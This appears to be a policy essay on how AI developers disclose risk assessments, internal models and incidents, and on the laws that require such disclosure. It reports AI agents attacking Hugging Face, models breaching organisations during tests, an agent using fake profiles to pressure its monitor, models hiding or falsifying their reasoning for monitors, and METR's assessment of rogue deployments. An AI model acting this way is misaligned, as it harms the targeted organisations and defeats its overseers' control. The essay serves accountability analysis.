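Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report. In the card, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic estimated from the AECI that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. It also fitted the trend 100 times, and 32 fits gave a factor of 2 or more. Anthropic still believed using the model internally did not accelerate its overall AI research by a factor of 2, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold.

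thezvi called this "motivated grasping at straws", since a company whose threshold is 2 can't rule out crossing it with an interval that extends to 2.28. He is right that the evidence can't support much confidence. But 1.88 describes the acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic's statement was about the effect of AI. If METR's estimate of 80% applied to the increase of 0.88, AI would account for 0.70 of it, and the factor from AI alone would be about 1.7. The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone accounted for a factor of 2.

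This calculation makes Anthropic's statement more plausible as a best guess, but the 80% is very uncertain. METR's comparison also starts from a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, so the factor would be higher if the comparison were with research done without any AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

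thezvi thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep it below the threshold. His reason is that METR had tested an early version that was better at it. He offers no direct evidence, and a developer could have innocent reasons for such a change. METR's 2025 list of assumptions included almost exactly this point, so METR, as an outside reviewer, could ask about it again.

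Based on its own tests of Mythos 5.2, METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Some of METR's other findings repeated what Anthropic had told it, such as that the model did better on AI research tasks than earlier models. Statements like this appear under the reviewer's name, but they are only as reliable as the developer that supplied the information.

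Meanwhile, Anthropic was telling investors something different in its amended S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. It had published the S-1 on 26 October and first amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that in this amendment the company said it might soon reach its threshold, had not found that any current model exceeded it, and was still evaluating the data. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the next amendment to 10 November, the day after the release of Mythos 5.2.

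By then Anthropic had decided that it had reached the threshold. According to the filing, as quoted by thezvi, the threshold applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" a specified degree of acceleration. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A customer who read only the card would have thought Anthropic was still below its threshold, while an investor who read the filing a day later would have learned the opposite. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because the card was about the effect of one model and the filing was about the company's future. But if the threshold depends on what Anthropic expects, the company should have put its expectations in the card too. It evidently could describe them in public, since it did so in the filing, where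 a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits.

The word "expect" also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to apply. They have the interval, so they can argue about whether 1.88 is close enough to 2, but they can't calculate what Anthropic expects from models they haven't seen.

### Whether the redactions were worth their cost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of its analysis of what might slow progress. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on redacted information. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's text, the report also contained a table showing which important evidence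 METR could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that METR worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the tradeoffs.

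METR recorded Anthropic's reasons but, according to Brinsa, didn't endorse them. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have interpreted it differently, so the redactions deprived the public of second opinions as well as facts. By contrast, METR had explicitly found in its 2025 review that the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

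McCandlish's argument, like other worries about speeding up rivals, justifies withholding methods better than results. Yet KSL reported that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A competitor can't copy an overall estimate, whether it is 1.7 or 2.3. Anthropic could plausibly reply that a breakdown by type of research would show competitors where to look, but it could have removed the breakdown and kept the total.

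Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish a worrying conclusion weeks before its planned stock market listing. If it had declined the assessment, the public would still have had only "not yet by a factor of 2" and the figures in its system cards. thezvi wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. That seems right for a single report, but if such redaction became normal, companies would get the credibility of an outside review while keeping nearly all the evidence to themselves.

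More people could examine the evidence without making it public. thezvi supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted Congress to read METR's full report. A second evaluator could also read the 100 pages under a confidentiality agreement and say whether it reached the same conclusions. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but an error or a lenient judgement by METR would be easier to find.

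McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its scaling policy. The report could clear up some of the confusion if Anthropic defines the factor precisely, separates the effect of AI from other causes and gives the probability that the factor exceeds 2. Anthropic could do this without explaining how it makes its research faster.

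## Delays in disclosing unreleased models and incidents

Outsiders can eventually test any model that goes on sale, but they can't see one that stays inside the company, and they often can't tell whose AI system caused an incident. The longer a developer waits to disclose an unreleased model or an incident, the longer reviewers such as METR may have to wait before they can examine it.

### Internal use before release, or without it

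Anthropic publishes a system card each time it releases a model, so the card can describe how staff used the model only after much of that use has happened. For example, Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of development, before the company published the card on 7 April 2026. A model that the company never releases may not get a card.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use, because developers can give a model access to their own systems and ordinary customers can't. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out that a model with this access could, if misaligned or compromised, manipulate safety research or poison the training data of its successors.

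Periodic risk reports cover unreleased models too, but outsiders still have to wait for them. In February 2026 Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. Its August report came out on the 14th and covered events up to 15 July, a lag of 30 days. Suppose a company publishes every T months with a lag of L months, and new models enter internal use at random times. Then, if outsiders learn of these models only from the reports:

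average wait = L + T/2, and longest wait = L + T

If a developer reports every six months with a one-month lag, outsiders wait four months for information on average and seven at most. Reporting every three months cuts the average wait to two and a half months and the maximum to four. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, outsiders who wait seven months miss as much progress as they used to miss in about 14.

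Anthropic reviews a model before its staff start using it widely. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, mostly involves discussions among key people, and relies mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. For a model it called Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls. thezvi welcomed the review but suggested that the main review should perhaps happen before wide internal use, since internal use may be the biggest danger. Outsiders who first hear of a model months later can no longer influence the decision to use it internally.

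### What developers could disclose about internal use

In April 2026 Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues proposed a list of what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Other researchers had defined internal deployment as use of a model that only the developer can access, a definition that would leave out a public model that also writes the developer's training code.

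The list has four categories, and the proposal answers objections to each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of computing power they use | Rivals learn about the company's strategy and may speed up their own research | Tell auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish rough summaries |
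| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering | This reveals how the company works, and heavy autonomy may attract criticism | Give the public a broad summary and trusted reviewers the details |
| Safeguards | How staff monitor the models; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn where the gaps are | Describe the model's training openly, but show the monitoring only to trusted reviewers |
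| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Companies may stop looking for problems that they would have to report | Let reviewers keep their findings confidential |

Companies might stop looking for problems, and this is hard to deal with. Confidential reviews might make them more willing to look, but the public would learn little from those reviews. Requiring particular checks, such as regular attempts to fool the monitors, would probably work better because a company couldn't choose to remain ignorant.

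Charnock and colleagues also worry that companies will defend their own rules as good enough by pointing to competitors with weaker ones. This is a drawback of making companies easier to compare, but outsiders need those comparisons to tell which companies have the weaker rules.

For companies unwilling to disclose the whole list, the proposal picks out four items that it considers valuable and fairly cheap:

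- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the abilities of internal models broadly differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Charnock and colleagues proposed that developers report whenever their internal use of AI changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came first. They preferred a separate report to a section in each system card, because some internal work has no connection to any particular release. They didn't settle what counts as a significant change, but they discussed counting anything that invalidates the developer's last published argument that its internal use is safe. That definition would spare developers from writing long reports when nothing has changed, but each developer would have to notice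 and admit that its own argument no longer held.

The proposal acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. It argues that developers still have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. But a record deters a company only if the company expects the truth to come out, and the truth about internal models often might not.

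### Anthropic's unreleased models

Ideally, one would measure the delay from the day a model finished training to the day the public first heard of it. If the only known starting point is a later date, when staff were already using the model, measuring from that date gives the minimum delay.

Anthropic first mentioned Model 2 in its August risk report, which had a lag of 30 days, so the delay in disclosing the model was at least that long. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used the model heavily for programming, for longer tasks it carried out by itself, and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The risk report also disclosed Model 1, which was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

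For outsiders who did not know about Model 2, the public models were a better guide to AI's general ability than to how well it could do Anthropic's own research. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, a lead thezvi considered worth about a month of progress. Its lead was considerably larger on a test of finding the root causes of problems Anthropic had previously solved, where it succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

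Outsiders had already heard about unreleased Anthropic models twice in the preceding weeks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and SiliconANGLE noted that one of these models was unreleased. On 10 August Anthropic published a mathematical result from an unreleased "research version" of Claude. It is hard to tell from these descriptions whether Anthropic meant one model or several. Developers could easily prevent this confusion by giving each internal model a permanent label and using it in every document, without revealing anything about how they built the model.

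More than three weeks before customers got access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI said that it was slowing the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold. It told a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Developers can evidently warn the public about a model while still testing it.

### Four companies in one report

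METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, avoided the problem of release dates by assessing companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their non-public information could be disclosed, METR wrote the public report.

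METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them able to withstand serious efforts to find and stop them.

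This was new information about models that the public couldn't test, but it went out of date quickly. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Four months after the assessment period, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's claim was about the agents of February and March, so the attack doesn't prove it wrong, but readers shouldn't have still been relying on it in July.

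METR openly acknowledged the concessions it made to keep the companies' cooperation. It tried not to invite comparisons between them, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies removed some interesting supporting details, and the text doesn't mark where. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. These concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but because of them readers can't tell whether all four had similar problems or one was much worse than the rest.

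### Results from models nobody else can use

Developers have been quicker to publish what unreleased models achieve. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that an employee asked the research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the zeros of a mathematical function. The model failed to solve it, but increased the fraction of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from that model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

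In November, soon after Anthropic's stock market listing, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reported that he had messaged the chief executive about making it public. He called the timing "horrible" but couldn't bear to wait any longer. Anthropic declined to comment.

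Outsiders can check some of these results without access to the model. Alpöge and Anthropic published proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts also came with Lean proofs. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran Alpöge's code on his own computer and knew of at least three other professionals who had verified it. OpenAI warned that its results without formal proofs could contain errors.

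A correct proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence about the model. Readers can't tell how reliable a model is without knowing how many problems it attempted. If OpenAI's model had tried 1,000 problems to produce the 722 manuscripts, it would have produced manuscripts for 72% of them. If it had tried 100,000, the share would be 0.7%. Readers also need to know how much the humans contributed. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, which suggests that he contributed more earlier.

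Outsiders also learn little about danger from these results. A model that can prove hard theorems is probably good at other kinds of reasoning too, but they can't infer from a proof whether the model deceives its monitors or stays within the limits people set for it. When a developer publishes an unreleased model's achievements but not its safety tests, the public mainly learns what helps the developer sell its next model.

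### Shelved models and worried staff

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later.

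Cases like this make system cards a biased sample. If developers release the models that pass their tests and shelve the ones that fail, most published cards will describe models that passed. Someone who reads every card may conclude that training usually produces well-behaved models, when it might produce a badly behaved one half the time. Developers could correct this with little effort by publishing a sentence or two on why they shelved each model, even without naming it.

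Employees are another source of information about unreleased models. On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that:

- the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones;
- the most advanced of these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests;
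- some models had hidden their reasoning, or written misleading reasoning to satisfy human monitors;
- staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, or to stop training new ones.

Some of them feared that executives would put profits before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

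Mills doesn't name the sources, the models or the tests, so outsiders can't check his claims. People who talk to journalists are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. But two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one, and the companies' own documents make parts of the account plausible. OpenAI, for example, had disclosed in September that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect than its predecessor's. The claim that the strongest models are nearly impossible to control goes well beyond anything in those documents. It may be true, but it deserves less confidence until someone who can be questioned supports it with details.

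Staff had raised concerns before the November article. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher left within days of each other in February, the latter citing ethical concerns. After the November article, Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sworn testimony would be better evidence than anonymous quotes, because Congress could ask which model, which test and when.

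If the companies kept their best models internal, they would reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders would also find the models harder to judge, since most of the disclosure described so far happens because a developer wants to release something.

### Incidents and who spoke first

An incident involves at least two delays. The first runs from the event to its discovery, and a long one suggests poor monitoring. The second runs from discovery to disclosure, and the developer can mostly control it. This second delay should be measured separately for the people affected and for the public, because the people affected may need to act at once.

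| Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public statement | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's technical report on 26 August | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests dating back to April 2026 | July, in a review prompted by the OpenAI case | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
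| Anthropic and OpenAI models take 19 unsanctioned actions in British cyber tests | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August | AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters don't run on contractors' chats, May 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 14 August | Anthropic |
| Incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | Unclear | Australian government on 10 September | Unclear | Unclear |
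| Google incident | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it after a press report | The press |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the likely attackers. OpenAI published its full account 37 days after identifying the agents, on the same day as outside investigators published theirs (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026; Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's initial delay was therefore a failure to notice rather than a decision to stay silent. A month or so is a reasonable time for a detailed investigation if the people affected hear the essentials much sooner.

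Anthropic's tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so some breaches may have gone unnoticed for about three months. thezvi stressed that Anthropic found them only because the events at OpenAI had triggered a large review. If that review began after 20 July, Anthropic went public within ten days of starting it, which is fast. Anthropic also disclosed the breaches before anyone else did.

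The first disclosure of an incident may be incomplete. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Greg Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully explained which period, models and kinds of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Without knowing the period, outsiders can't work out how common such breaches are. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

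The British case came to light because an external evaluator was running the tests. When an evaluator may publish its own findings, the developer no longer controls the timing of disclosure. Most of the 19 actions involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In the worst case, described in an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), an agent reportedly tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

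Failures inside a company can stay hidden for longer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report, about four months after the failure ended. There was no hacked company to announce it first, so the public depended entirely on Anthropic to disclose it. Anthropic deserves credit for doing so, although a failure like this arguably shouldn't wait for the next periodic report.

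The developer notified the Australian government of the Medicare portal incident 84 days after it happened. How bad this delay was depends on when the developer found out. If it discovered the incident on 9 September, it reported it quickly but had monitored its systems badly. If it knew in June, it waited nearly three months to tell a government about an incident involving a service that holds citizens' health information.

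The usual delay is probably longer than these. The table can only include disclosed incidents, so it omits the longest delays, which haven't ended yet.

Companies can also be late to disclose how they responded to an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused riskier kinds of training on unreleased models for several weeks, but by then it had already resumed most of that training. Outsiders therefore could not judge beforehand whether resuming was safe, though they could learn that Anthropic had added an automatic monitor and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

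### What software security does differently

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it a fixed period to repair the flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The delay protects users, because publishing the details before a repair exists would mainly help attackers.

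Under coordinated disclosure, the party that has to fix the problem learns about it at the start, and only the public waits. In the Medicare case, the Australian government was the party that needed to know, and it waited 84 days. Comparing that delay with the 90 days used in coordinated disclosure would therefore be misleading, even though it was shorter.

A security researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product usually has no reason to hide it, and the disclosure deadline stops the maker from stalling. When a developer's own model causes an incident, the developer is often both the one who discovers it and the one with a reason to hide it. Nobody else can set a disclosure deadline unless the victim, an evaluator or a journalist also finds out.

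Developers sometimes have good reasons to delay disclosure. If a way into a system is still open, the developer should wait to publish the details until it is closed. The developer may also need time to find out which model was responsible, because a hasty statement could blame the wrong one. Neither reason justifies a delay in telling the affected organisation, because the developer can say "our system may have accessed yours on this date" before it understands how the access happened.

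The case for delay is usually weaker for unreleased models, since there is often nothing to repair. Mythos Preview was partly an exception, because software makers needed time to fix the flaws it found. But Anthropic could announce the model and its general abilities while keeping those flaws secret. Competition might justify waiting a few weeks before disclosing that a new model exists. Waiting until the next product launch is harder to justify, because by then the company's staff may have been relying on the model for months.

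A fixed deadline would work best if developers committed to it before they knew what they would have to disclose. They could promise to notify affected organisations within three days of discovering an incident, and to tell the public within 30 days unless a named outside body agreed to an extension. The exact length of these deadlines matters less than who can extend them. Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on software makers mainly because they can't extend it themselves.

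## Disclosure required by law

A legislature can set a disclosure deadline that the developer cannot extend. By early December 2026, California and the European Union had disclosure laws in force for the largest AI models, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress had passed nothing comparable, but developers that sell shares also have duties to investors. Under all of these laws, the developer still writes the documents and usually chooses the tests, so it keeps some control over what it discloses.

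### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Many worrying cases fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged 1,000 users to harm themselves, one at a time, no single incident would be large enough to qualify.

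A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It still sets its own thresholds, but if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because breaking the framework can now lead to a fine, the framework is somewhat better evidence of what the developer will do than it used to be. But the risk of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the promises vaguer.

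A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers only have to state basics such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains the required information is enough. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. So if a company gives a model to cyber defenders first and the public later, its report is probably due when the defenders get access.

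Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If a developer reports every three months without a lag, the state learns about a new internal model after about six weeks on average, while outsiders who rely on a six-monthly risk report with a one-month lag wait an average of four months. But only officials who need the summaries may read them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

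The deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days or 24 hours, start when the developer discovers the incident. They put no pressure on a developer that fails to notice one. The law also counts only four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
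- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only under the fourth heading, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely escaped from a badly built test. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal is sensible and suggests that the current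 law doesn't clearly cover the summer's incidents.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation that its model has broken into, although other laws on data breaches may. The public will get only anonymised totals, in an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from January 2027. Because there are so few large developers, detailed totals could reveal which company they came from, so the office may keep the report vague.

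### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact the documents that SB 53 requires them to publish in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, as they did with Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. An investigator can later check whether the redaction was justified.

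However, a developer that only has to publish a summary can leave out a lot without redacting anything. SB 53's rule on redactions also covers only the developer's own documents. If outside reviewers agree not to mention redactions, as those in OpenAI's pilot did, the rule probably doesn't help readers of their review.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This ban would be hard to apply to Anthropic's August statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. A court might not consider the statement to be about catastrophic risk, and even if it did, Anthropic could plausibly claim good faith because the statement matched its best guess.

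Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under these rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to change such a company's behaviour, but an investigation might, as might a public finding that it misled people about a catastrophe.

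SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover people in other jobs or conversations with journalists. Most of the staff who spoke to Mills for the November article about unreleased models probably couldn't rely on it.

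### Audits, regulators and the European Union

SB 53 requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require it to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Illinois, by contrast, included independent audits in its SB 315. An auditor can compare what a company published with its records, which readers can't do.

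New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted when both were still bills. Developers will often know little after three days, but they can send a short first report and correct it later, as California explicitly allows, so their limited knowledge isn't a strong objection to the deadline.

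The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a detailed report on the model and its risks before putting it on the European market. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

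According to a California State Senate press release on SB 53, European developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California requires developers to publish theirs. Private disclosure suits details that could help attackers, and it lets at least one expert reader see the full argument. But if that reader is slow or lenient, nobody else can tell. Publication lets many people look for mistakes, but in a much less detailed document.

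The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. Developers have two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit the five-day category much more easily than it would fit SB 53, if the European rules covered the experimental models involved.

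The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. These requests let the Commission choose what to ask for. A developer writing its own report can choose a favourable comparison, but this is harder when the Commission asks for every score on a particular test. The Commission can also test the model itself. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

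California and the EU also require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Californian law in December 2025 and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The state replied that the law required only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The case later went to appeal, where the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, joined a brief supporting California.

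If, as California argues in its defence, a company can comply with the law without revealing anything a rival would value, then a description as general as the one OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2 would probably be enough. That would make the law easier to defend in court but less useful to readers.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main disclosure | Who receives it | Deadline for reporting incidents | Consequence of a violation |
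|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Framework; risk summaries at deployment; summaries on internal use | Public; only the state for internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Safety protocols; incidents | Public for protocols; state for incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
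| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Full report on each model and its risks | AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal discussion draft of June 2026 | Not enacted | Framework; risk results before release; audits every six months | Public; auditors see everything | Not settled | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
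| White House accord | Voluntary | Commitments on internal controls | No fixed audience | None | None in the accord itself |
| US securities law | In force | Risks that matter to investors | Investors and the public | None specific to AI models | Investors can sue for their losses |

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and the Trump administration has tried to use this power against state AI rules. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out on 29 November that none of these measures was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center,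 a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

Congress can override state AI laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would have blocked for three years state rules on how companies build AI systems. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This might have been a good trade for outsiders, who would have temporarily lost SB 53's protections but gained checks that California had dropped.

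The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. On 19 November, Trahan proposed replacing this ban with a federal minimum, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, which would also add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models. The Democrats won both houses in November, so Trahan's version has better prospects from January than it had in the summer.

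Companies object that a floor leaves them with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His argument is less persuasive for the laws discussed here, because their heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

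### Voluntary federal arrangements

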